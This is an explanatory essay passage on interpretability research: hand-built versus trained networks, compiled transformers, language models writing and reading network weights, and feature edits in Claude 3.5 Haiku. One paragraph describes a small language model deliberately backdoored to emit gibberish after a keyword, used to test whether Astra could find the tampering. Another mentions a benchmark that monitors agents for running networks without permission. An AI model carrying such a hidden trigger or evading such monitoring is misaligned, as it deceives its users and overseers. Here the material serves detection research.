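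Neurons 1 and 2 are silent when their inputs cancel, like the hidden neurons of network B, the XOR network that compares its inputs.

The labels in this example don't share neurons, but sharing lets a small number of neurons represent many labels. Ten neurons provide 252 different sets of five. The network makes a mistake when all of a wrong label's neurons are silent, because that label then ties with the right one at zero. Giving each label more neurons makes such ties less likely, but each neuron must then stay silent for more facts, which leaves fewer tokens with a weight of 1. The researchers tried a range of set sizes and kept the best.

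### How many facts the weights hold

The researchers measured how many facts networks of several sizes could store. The number of weights in these networks grows with the square of a size setting called the model dimension. When the researchers required 90 per cent accuracy, the number of facts grew as the model dimension to the power of 1.93 for handwritten weights and 1.97 for trained ones. Doubling the model dimension therefore multiplied the number of facts by about 3.8 for handwritten weights and 3.9 for trained ones. But trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as handwritten networks of the same size.

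The gap shrank to a factor of about 3.5 when the researchers kept the handwritten input weights and trained only the output weights. Random input weights with trained output weights did much worse, so the handwritten input weights help. But they still cause part of the shortfall, because a gap remained after the output weights were trained.

When 100 per cent accuracy was required, the fully handwritten networks fell further behind as size increased, and at one size they stored about 27 times fewer facts. The researchers suspect a flaw in their algorithm. A method that relies on avoiding accidental ties has difficulty meeting this standard, because a single tie makes it fail.

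The trained networks are also an unreliable benchmark, because their capacity depends on how well gradient descent works. One design, which rescaled its activations and had no biases, learned surprisingly few facts. When a reader of the challenge copied in weights from a similar network without the rescaling, the design labelled all 672 facts correctly, although training had never got it beyond 504. A handwritten network could therefore beat a trained one just because training had gone badly.

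The handwritten weights also differ from trained ones. The handwritten input weights are all −1, 0 or 1. In networks that learned the same number of facts by training, the input weights form three clusters, and in networks trained to full capacity they are much more spread out. The handwritten output weights take two values, while the distribution of trained output weights has positive and negative peaks and a small one at zero. Trained networks seem to store facts as patterns of active neurons, whereas the handwritten ones use silent neurons.

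Ablation could test that last difference. In the handwritten network, switching off a neuron never lowers the right label's score and can only raise the scores of wrong labels. Without neuron 3, for example, "Ann tea" gives Monday and Friday a score of 0 each. In a network that marks the right label with active neurons, switching off one of those neurons should lower that label's score.

### Constructions that store more

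If the network has one more neuron than there are input tokens, the researchers can store a label for every possible pair. Each first token has its own selector neuron and a large negative weight to all the other selectors, which switches them off. The second token's weight to the remaining selector is simply the number of the correct label. The extra neuron always has an activation of 1. If the labels are numbered from 1 and the selector's activation is $z$, one way to pick out the right label is to give label $m$ the score

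$$2mz - m^2$$

with an output weight of $2m$ from every selector and $-m^2$ from the extra neuron. For $z = 2$, labels 1, 2 and 3 score 3, 4 and 3, so label 2 wins.

The researchers think this is close to the most such a network can store. The method is easy to understand because the second tokens' weights are a table of answers. But they doubt training would find it, since only two neurons are active for each fact. It is also fragile, because a disturbance of more than half a unit to the selector's activation can change the label.

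Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave another construction in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a transformer layer that contains the neurons.) Their neurons are gated, which means each one multiplies two weighted totals together. The simplest version is also a table of answers. The input for the pair $(i, j)$ has a 1 in place $i$, a −1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The gates let through only row $i$ of a table of weights. The entry in column $j$ of that row is the negative of the desired output, so multiplying it by the input's −1 gives the desired output.

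For more general inputs, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random. Requiring every fact to produce its target then gives a set of linear equations for the other input weights, which a computer can solve exactly. To save parameters, they make each target a short code for the answer, which a random table expands into a full output. The number of parameters grows with the number of facts at the same rate as in trained networks, but trained networks need about 20 times fewer. When they used gradient descent for both stages, the gap narrowed to about 4 times, so the two-stage layout itself seems to account for part of the gap.

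The challenge's researchers came across this construction just before publishing. In preliminary tests on their task, an adapted version stored more facts than both their handwritten network and the one with trained output weights, but far fewer than a fully trained network. They kept their own method because this construction also looked unlike anything gradient descent would learn.

In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, presented a simpler recipe. It relies on Hebbian memory, a decades-old design for storing pairs of items. Let $k_i$ be the vector for a key, such as France, and $v_i$ the vector for its value, such as Paris. For a query $q$, the layer's output is

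$$\sum_i v_i\,\langle \phi(k_i), \phi(q)\rangle, \qquad \phi(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx)$$

Here $A$ and $G$ are random tables of weights, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the angle brackets measure similarity. Every stored value contributes to the output in proportion to how similar its key is to the query. If the query is France, Paris gets a large weight and the other capitals get small ones, which interfere with the answer. Garcia and colleagues show that, for evenly spread keys and values, this interference stays small enough if the number of parameters grows as $F\log F$, where $F$ is the number of facts, and that no method can achieve slower growth. Their best variant, which fits $A$ and $G$ by least squares, needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer, and at most 3 times as many inside a one-layer transformer.

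Inside a transformer, attention gives the layer only an approximate version of the key. Garcia and colleagues found that a layer could store every fact correctly on exact keys and still give wrong answers in a transformer until the right value's score was well above the others. Counting the facts a layer gets right on exact keys does not measure this margin.

They also prove that any layer of this kind is exactly a Hebbian memory once its features are rescaled in a certain way. The proof only needs the features to vary in enough directions. A layer with random weights normally meets that condition and is then a Hebbian memory of its own meaningless outputs, so the theorem can't show how training stores facts. Their plain-language account, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as "constructive, rather than mechanistic" and lists how pretrained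 language models store facts as an open question.

### Equal capacity and a different mechanism

*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a smaller experiment, which compares a hand-built network with a trained one of the same size. The task is to distinguish the names of eight famous athletes, such as Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, from mixtures such as Peyton Ruth. The hand-built network has six neurons. Each neuron responds to four of the athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. The network answers "famous" only if three neurons are active, so it rejects Peyton Ruth, which activates two.

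They then trained a network with six neurons on the same task. A couple of its neurons worked in this way, but others formed pairs that used an unexpected method. In these pairs, the input weights for a famous person's first name and surname add up to 0, such as 1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, or 2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. A mismatched name such as Peyton Ruth gives a total of 1. Neither neuron is active when the total is 0, but one is active for positive totals and the other for negative totals, and activity in either counts against "famous".

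A second network built with this mechanism has two neurons that can recognise any number of names, provided that no first name or surname appears twice, but they don't record which athlete the name belongs to. The first construction had the same number of neurons as the trained network and solved the same task, so only examining the trained network's neurons revealed that the construction was an incomplete account. The experiment also shows that a network can learn to signal an answer with inactive neurons, at least for a yes-or-no question.

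One of the researchers later commented that AI agents, working for a few days with the post as their instructions, had closed the capacity gap in the memorisation challenge. Their handwritten constructions stored about as many facts as trained networks and sometimes slightly more, though the researchers were still checking them before publication. An agent that tries many programs and keeps the best is also searching, but among algorithms instead of weights. Its program can still serve as an explanation, but only if someone can read it and say why it works.

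The original post had warned that matching a trained network's capacity would not necessarily mean understanding that network. The researchers therefore asked the agents for constructions whose weights and neuron activity patterns also look like those of trained networks. They worried that this target was too vague, but the agents seemed to be making progress.

A constructed network can match a trained one's overall distribution of weights without resembling it in other ways, since randomly shuffling a network's weights would preserve that distribution but destroy the stored facts. A construction that stores facts as training does should also lose them in the same way when someone adds noise or removes a neuron. One reader, whose own solution was less robust than the trained networks, asked the researchers whether the agents' constructions had the same problem.

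## Networks compiled from programs or written by language models

Researchers could compare the handwritten networks in the memorisation challenge with trained ones, but many hand-built networks have no trained counterpart. To build one, someone plans how the network should solve a task and then finds weights that carry out the plan. Since 2023, a compiler has been able to find such weights for small transformers, and in November 2026 a group at MIT reported that a language model could both plan a network and write its weights.

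### From program to transformer

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that translates programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can perform. An instruction that processes each position in a text separately becomes a layer of neurons, and an instruction that combines information from different positions becomes an attention head.

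One example program works out, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x:

```
is_x    = (tokens == "x")
so_far  = select(indices, indices, <=)
share_x = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The program marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. For each position it then selects that position and all earlier ones, and averages the marks over the selection. The input "x a c x" gives:

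| Position | Letter | `is_x` | Positions selected | `share_x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 2 | ½ |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | ⅓ |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | ½ |

In the compiled transformer, each position has a list of numbers that every layer can read and add to. Tracr uses each entry in the list to represent one thing. One entry is 1 if the letter is x, another is 1 if the letter is a, and another is 1 if this is the third position. The entries for `is_x` and `share_x` start at zero. To fill in `is_x`, a neuron only needs a weight of 1 from the entry for the letter x.

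An attention head does the rest. Its weights give position $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ of 1 if it comes no later than position $i$, and 0 otherwise. The share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$ is then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\beta s_{ik}}}$$

where $\beta$ is a large constant. If $\beta = 10$, position 3 gives about a third of its attention to each of the first three positions and about 0.00002 to position 4. Weighting the marks 1, 0, 0 and 1 by these shares gives 0.3333, as the program requires.

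### Test cases with a known answer

Anyone who compiles a network from a program knows what each weight is for, which is rarely true of a trained network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers therefore have little to check a circuit-finding tool's answers against, but with a compiled network they can compare those answers with the program.

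*Circuit Compositions* (2024) used four compiled networks like this. For the programs that copy, reverse and swap the items in a short list, its method recovered every neuron the compiled network uses. The fourth program, echo, gave the right output only 42 per cent of the time once compiled, and the method recovered a circuit with the same behaviour. A good tool should do this, because it is meant to find the mechanism in the network, including any mistakes.

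RASP programs are hard to write, so *TracrBench* (2024) used language models to write most of its 121 programs, and people wrote the ones the models couldn't. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) used Tracr to generate pairs of programs and weights, and proposed training a model on these pairs to translate weights back into RASP.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), their attention heads make all-or-nothing selections, they often have more layers than they need, and their vectors are much longer than a trained transformer would use. The vector length matters most because it leaves room for every variable to have its own entry, so an interpretability tool can pass a test on a compiled network without being able to handle superposition, where variables share entries. A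 tool that fails the test is probably faulty, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on a trained network.

To narrow this gap, the transformers in a collection called InterpBench are trained so that swapping activations between runs has the same effect as in the compiled networks. Their weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network, but the known answer is only as reliable as the training, whereas in a compiled network it follows from the construction.

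*Tracr* also suggests replacing parts of a trained network with compiled parts, much as Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with a formula in their modular addition network. Of the uses the paper lists, this one would directly test an explanation of a trained network.

### A puzzle and a contest

A hand-built network can behave in ways its builder did not plan. The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights as a puzzle and invited people to work out what it does. The network outputs 0 for almost any text. A student named Alex saw immediately that it had not been trained, because its weights are all whole numbers.

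The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed ones. For a number $v$ and its fixed counterpart $x$, they compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-x+1)$$

which is 1 if $v = x$ and 0 for every other whole number. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if every number matches.

Alex found the rest much harder. He merged neurons that only passed a value along, which reduced about 2 million of them to 75,000, but his solver still could not find an input that produced a 1. Then he noticed that the layer widths follow a pattern that repeats 32 times. That suggested a hash function, a procedure that scrambles text into a code of fixed length and is very hard to reverse. He tried several common hash functions, and MD5 gave the same numbers as the network.

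The network does not match MD5 for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex paired the network's neurons with MD5's variables and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which store the length of the text incorrectly. For a length of 384 bits, MD5 needs the four numbers 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 plus 1 × 256), but the network stores 384, 0, 0, 0. Jane Street told him that the bug was an accident. The builders had set every weight and were still wrong about some inputs, although people who reason from a working copy usually assume it works as its builders intended.

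AdderBoard, a public leaderboard that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, compares hand-built and trained networks on the same task. The aim is to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. The code that runs the transformer must be generic, so that the weights, not the code, do the adding. In spring 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, and both added every test pair correctly.

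In the memorisation challenge, trained weights had done far better than handwritten ones. But addition follows a rule that people know, and a hand-coded adder does not have to be one that gradient descent could find. Papailiopoulos calls hand-coded entries constructive proofs that a design can represent addition. They don't show how trained adders work, and the descriptions on the leaderboard suggest that trained and hand-coded adders use different methods. Several of the smallest hand-coded entries represent or read out digits with a quadratic formula, while the two smallest trained ones place digits on a circle or an arc.

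### Breakout in a single reply

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November 2026. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) applies the idea to steering a real tractor. It defines weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, guided by a description in ordinary language and without gradient descent. The blog post also reports edits to a small language model and to a network that drives a simulated car. In the writing experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started from networks whose weights were all zero.

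Astra received the rules and source code of three games from MinAtar, a miniature version of the Atari games with a screen of 10 by 10 cells. It had to write the weights of a game-playing network in a single reply, without tools to run code or test the network. Takehi's group compared the results with those of networks of the same design that it had trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method of learning from rewards.

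The day after the post appeared, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day attempt to reproduce it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes their work. The table combines the scores from that attempt with the original scores, which Kundu (2026) reports in *Same Fix, Different Weights*.

| Game | Astra, original | Astra, replication | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
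|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550, 307 | 16 | 25 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 6 | 89 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 (average) | 26 | 55 |

The Breakout result held up. However, PPO with better settings has reached about 679 on MinAtar's Breakout, which makes the comparison with training less impressive. The study reporting that score may have computed it differently. With 500 million steps, PPO beat the original written network clearly on Seaquest and slightly on Asterix.

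To test whether Astra was recalling a Breakout network from its training data, Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks that play two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. These networks averaged 515 on both versions. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on the new versions, so Astra must have worked from the code of each version.

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the MIT post's network are not zero, and the network uses only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two of these track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column, and the network ignores the bricks.

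Many of the weights are in the hundreds, which makes neurons act like switches. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Kundu a network that drives an underpowered car out of a valley. One neuron computes $\tanh(1000v)$, where $v$ is the car's velocity and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The neuron outputs 0.995 at a velocity of 0.003 and −0.995 at −0.003, so its output effectively depends only on the direction of travel. The network pushes the car in that direction.

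Kundu found that every network Claude wrote in one reply implements a controller that engineers already know. To balance a pole on a cart, Claude used a single neuron that adds up the cart's position $x$, its velocity $\dot{x}$, the pole's angle $\theta$ and its rate of turning $\dot{\theta}$:

$$s = x + 1.7\,\dot{x} + 19\,\theta + 3.5\,\dot{\theta}$$

The sign of $s$ decides which way to push. The network has six non-zero numbers out of 4,610 and got a perfect score in all three attempts. To land a spacecraft, Claude rebuilt from memory a rule that comes with the simulator. It did badly at swinging up a two-part pendulum, for which it had no good formula. Claude's best network scored −173 on this task, compared with −91 for a network trained for only 100,000 steps.

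Writing the plan as code was easier than translating it into weights. Goworek and colleagues asked older models for both a Python program and a network. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks score between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. The improvement between July and September was mainly in translating programs into weights.

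### Reading a written network back as code

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to two AI agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other Astra, and asked each to translate it into Python. The agents had the weights and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with code but were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game. The Claude agent finished in about six minutes and the Astra agent in about four.

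Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games they averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network. The agents also agreed on what the neurons were for, with two for the ball's direction and four for its landing point. This matched the plan Astra stated when it wrote the weights.

The researchers repeated the exercise with weaker networks that other models had written, including one that scored 1 point. The translations again made the same choices as the networks in every state tested, including the bad choices. A translator that had written a sensible Breakout program instead would have failed this test because its program would have played better than the network. The hand-built transformer for Casper's challenge would have failed a similar test for the same reason.

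These explanations are among the most complete for any game-playing network, but the networks were unusually easy to explain. Like the networks Tracr produces, they carry out an explicit plan, and most of their weights are zero. A network that learned Breakout by PPO has almost no zero weights, and its weights have a typical size of 0.08. The translation experiment did not include such a network.

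### A task with no short program

Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for a network that labels images of handwritten digits, again in one reply, with no tools and without seeing any of the images. They chose this task because, unlike Breakout, which can be played with a few rules, recognising handwriting has no known short list of rules.

| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 digits |
|---|---|
| Astra's written networks (three runs) | 56, 47 and 46 per cent |
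| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82 per cent |
| Training a network of the same design | 97 per cent |

The first layer of Astra's networks detected ink in particular regions, strokes and bars, and the insides of loops. The second layer compared the results with several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognised between 74 and 86 per cent of the zeros and ones but only about a fifth of the nines. Astra also wrote new networks for digits turned on their side, and these scored about the same as the networks for upright digits, so it wasn't copying stored weights. The networks beat the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so Astra could turn a general idea of what digits look like into working weights. But that idea was less useful than the average images, which a few lines of code can compute.

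### Reading the weights of a trained network

Language models can also try to work out what a network does from its weights, which bears more directly on explaining trained networks. In the MIT post, Astra was given a list of weights for each of four trained networks and named the game each one played. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both named the game in all 12 of their attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each table of weights, both models did no better than chance.

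The results with shuffled weights show that the models used the numbers, but not that they followed the computation. Shuffling also destroys the layout of the first layer, and that layout alone reveals a lot about the game. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activation of its input, so if a cell of the grid never contains a ball, the weights from that cell's ball input never receive an update from the game and keep their small starting values. The large weights therefore form a map of where each kind of object appears. When they are plotted as a picture, a person can recognise Breakout's paddle along the bottom row and Pac-Man's maze at a glance.

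To separate layout from mechanics, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that otherwise does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. Another was a reverse Space Invaders, in which the player is an asteroid falling towards a ship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but it missed that the ship fires the hazards and called the game Frogger every time.

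The third was a shooting game in which the player never leaves the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one of three runs, Astra argued that these two actions must do something other than move the player, since they had strong weights of their own, and concluded that they fire at targets above and below. Astra had to infer this from what the network does, because no map of the first layer could have shown it.

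Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and actions so that the networks' shape would not reveal the task. The padded networks happened to have the shape of a lunar landing task, and Claude named that task in 26 of 28 attempts. With different padding, it named a game that matched the new shape in 21 of 28 attempts, and in none of those did it notice the unused inputs. It noticed them in the other seven and named the right task each time.

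Claude did much better when Kundu asked it which attention heads copy earlier text. He gave it a Python session with the middle layers of three small language models, and forbade it to run them. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that scored highest when Kundu measured the running model. Claude used the session to multiply tables of weights and see which heads pass information to which others, a known method from the interpretability literature that let it recover part of the real mechanism. When asked what language the same models had learned, it defaulted to English every time, including for models that had learned Python code and romanised Japanese.

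In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tried to measure these abilities while ruling out trial and error. Their software monitors the arithmetic that an AI agent does on the weights and flags any sequence that amounts to running the network without permission. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 on ten reading tasks and 0.86 on six writing tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74 and 0.83. The smaller DeepSeek v4-flash averaged 0.47 on reading and 0 on writing. These are minimum scores, since flagged runs count as zero until someone reviews them. The controls don't prevent an agent from relying on what it remembers about similar networks when it reads the weights.

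### Moving the labels

Ahmed (2026) tested for that kind of reliance on memory in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. He trained small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave their weights to Claude Opus 5.5 as plain text, with no tools and no names for the outputs. Some of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten categories. In its standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 are animals.

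Claude named the dataset with 90 per cent confidence and correctly noted that the final weights separate the four vehicles from the six animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's computation and accuracy unchanged. Someone who had traced the features of a ship through the layers would still find it at its new output, but someone relying on the usual order would get the names wrong.

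Claude found the group at 2, 4, 5 and 7, so it had read the weights. It then decided the outputs followed the standard order. It mistook the car and the truck for a deer and a horse, and its interpretations of nine pairs of categories were all wrong. When Ahmed shuffled the weights instead, Claude's confidence fell to 45 per cent, but its best guess was still CIFAR-10.

Claude made similar errors with less famous datasets. It named CIFAR-10 as the dataset for all three networks that had learned to classify fast food. Another network sorted satellite images into six kinds of land with 99.57 per cent accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs. Claude correctly connected a feature for dark green to output 4, but labelled that output "frog" instead of trees.

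Claude was much better at local arithmetic. Some layers keep a running average of how much their activations vary. This average starts at 1 and by default keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each training step, so after three steps $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of the starting value is left. From values near this number, Claude correctly worked out that one network had trained for about three steps.

Ahmed ran most conditions only once, and used a different model from the one in the MIT post. Tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may also be too much for any reader, so the results don't show that Claude could never trace a computation. He suggests a more direct test in which a model is given the weights and one input and asked for the exact outputs.

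Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models, one of which learned to write gibberish after a certain keyword, and asked Astra which one someone had tampered with and why. Astra chose correctly in all ten runs but gave a mistaken reason. Each time, it pointed to a few rare word fragments that only the tampered model had learned anything about, and misidentified them as the trigger. The fragments were probably traces of the gibberish, and Astra never found the keyword. The score alone would not have revealed this mistake.

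### Knowing a solution and explaining a network

Writing a network for a task shows that the writer knows a way to do the task and can express it in weights. Astra's Breakout network cannot be a replica of the PPO network that scored 25, because the two play differently. Astra's network plays by predicting where the ball will land, but that gives no evidence about what the PPO network learned.

To test an explanation of a trained network, a language model would have to write a replica from its reading of that network, and researchers would have to check that the replica matches the network in mechanism as well as behaviour. None of the experiments above did this with a trained network. The translations of written networks came closest, and Ahmed's reordered labels show how to design such a test so that a remembered answer fails.

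Researchers can still use a written network to decide what to look for in a trained one. For example, they could check a trained Breakout network for neurons that predict the ball's landing point, and ablate them to see whether the paddle moves to the wrong place. Gromov similarly compared trained weights with his formula for modular addition.

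## Edits whose effects the explanation predicted

If two neurons in a trained Breakout network compute how the ball will bounce off the side walls, ablating them should make the paddle wait beside the wall whenever the ball is about to bounce off it. The network should catch all other balls as before. This prediction is more specific than a drop in the score.

An edit fully tests the explanation that guided it only if the researcher uses that explanation to predict, before making the edit, both what will change and what will stay the same. An edit found by training on examples of the desired behaviour doesn't qualify, however well it works. A successful change to a stored fact doesn't qualify either, unless the success depended on a correct account of how the model stores that fact.

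### Measuring an edit

Take an invented language model that writes "colour" in British texts and "color" in American ones. A researcher claims that one component carries the information that a text is British. Removing it should make the model write "color" in British texts and leave other words alone. The results might look like this:

| Part removed | Probability of "colour" in British texts | Divergence on other text |
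|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| The predicted component | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| A random component of the same size | 0.85 | 0.037 |
| The whole layer | 0.05 | 2.0 |

The last column is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit. If the model gave "is" a probability of 0.9 and "was" 0.1 before the edit, and 0.8 and 0.2 afterwards, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037$$

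Removing the whole layer has the largest effect on "colour", but it disrupts everything else too, so it doesn't support the claim. The random component causes as much disruption as the predicted one, but it lowers the probability of "colour" by only 0.05, while the predicted one lowers it by 0.80. Without that comparison, the researcher couldn't tell whether any edit of this size would have worked.

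Many edits have an adjustable strength. If a researcher keeps raising it until the predicted word appears, the result is weaker evidence for the explanation than if they had fixed the strength in advance.

### The animal-head edit

The edit in Olah's 2020 talk removed a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to an animal's head and neck facing right. Olah and colleagues had published the explanation behind the edit three months earlier. They found that the network handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways, which run through three layers and inhibit each other. Later neurons respond to a head from either pathway. They pointed out that the network could have used a simpler method, detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of which way the head faces.

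The XOR networks from earlier show why removing one neuron can distinguish these accounts. Let $a$ be 1 for a left-facing head and $b$ be 1 for a right-facing one. Network B has a neuron for each case, so removing $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ leaves the output at 1 for left-facing heads and lowers it to 0 for right-facing ones. Network A only counts how many of its inputs are 1, so removing either of its neurons has the same effect on both kinds of head.

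Olah reported that the network misclassified animals facing right, as the two-pathway account predicts. That is evidence against the jumble, provided that the network still recognised animals facing left. Olah gave the result in one line, without error rates or a figure for left-facing animals. The size of the effect would have been informative too, because the essay mentions more direct routes from parts of a head to the later neurons that bypass both pathways. The essay announced a plan to test the account by editing weights, so the explanation was public before the result, but it didn't include a numerical prediction.

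### Swapping one state for another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes more elaborate edits that researchers at the AI company Anthropic made to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model then in commercial use. To avoid relying on polysemantic neurons, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network that learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from a much larger set of features. Theirs had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which records how strongly the active features contribute to one another and to the output. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method. The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers had to check it by editing the original model.

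The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The rival explanation is that the model has memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital stayed much the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

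If the model had relied only on a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas would not have changed the answer. The edit therefore rules out this shortcut as the whole explanation, but the graph's direct connections from Dallas to Austin show that it exists alongside the two-step route. The edit doesn't rule out that California features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is, and the Texas features do promote "Austin" directly, as well as through later features. Making the same swap in a question about a state's largest city would help to settle this, since the answer should then be Los Angeles rather than Sacramento.

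The researchers also tried replacing Texas with places that are not US states, and some of these swaps needed stronger injections. They suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit, but this is their interpretation of the result and they had not predicted it.

An edit to the model's arithmetic had a more specific outcome. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the model can get the last two digits by adding 36 to 59. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active when the model predicts the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, and an edit that merely disrupted the calculation would probably not have produced it.

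Another set of edits tested whether changing the operation would leave the language of the answer unchanged. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. In each case the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question, which supports the claim that it represents the operation separately from the language. However, the answer changed only when the synonym features were raised to about four times their natural activation, and the researchers used six times.

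Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the edits, but they did not formally preregister their hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. Part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their procedure holds activations at the edited values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects there cannot differ from those in the graph. They therefore give most weight to the model's final output.

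They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of the successes. The edits are good evidence that these particular mechanisms exist in the model, but we can't use them to estimate how often a plausible graph would fail such a test.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". It might have written most of the line before looking for a rhyme, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and planned the line around it. The graph was evidence of planning, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline, before the model had written any of the second line.

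The explanation predicted that suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline would make the line end in "habit" and change the words leading up to the rhyme, and both happened. When the researchers suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green", the final word changed only if they made the edit at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One line shown as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

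The change in the earlier words is the best evidence that the model wasn't improvising, because the earlier words of an improvised line would not depend on a rhyme the model had yet to choose. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the edit on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In each, the edit had an effect at only one position, which was the last token before the rhyming word or, in one case, the token before that. Editing the newline had no effect. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

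Jacopin also injected random features. These too had their largest effect at the last token, but none gave the word it favoured a probability above 0.003. The effect is therefore largest at the last token at least partly because an edit there affects the output most directly, while an effect as large as 0.48 or 0.85 is specific to the rhyme features. Without the random features, readers might have concluded that the model chooses the word at the last token.

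When Jacopin edited the newline and let the models write the whole line, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples from one set of runs. The rhyme didn't change. He then replaced all the newline's activations with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. This is close to the test in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which counts a position as a planning site only if replacing its activations this way redirects the rhyme.

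Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition, not a refutation. His models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he had to choose features by the words they promote, which favours features that act just before the model writes a word. Replacing all the activations avoids that bias, so it is his strongest evidence that these small models don't store a rhyme at the newline.

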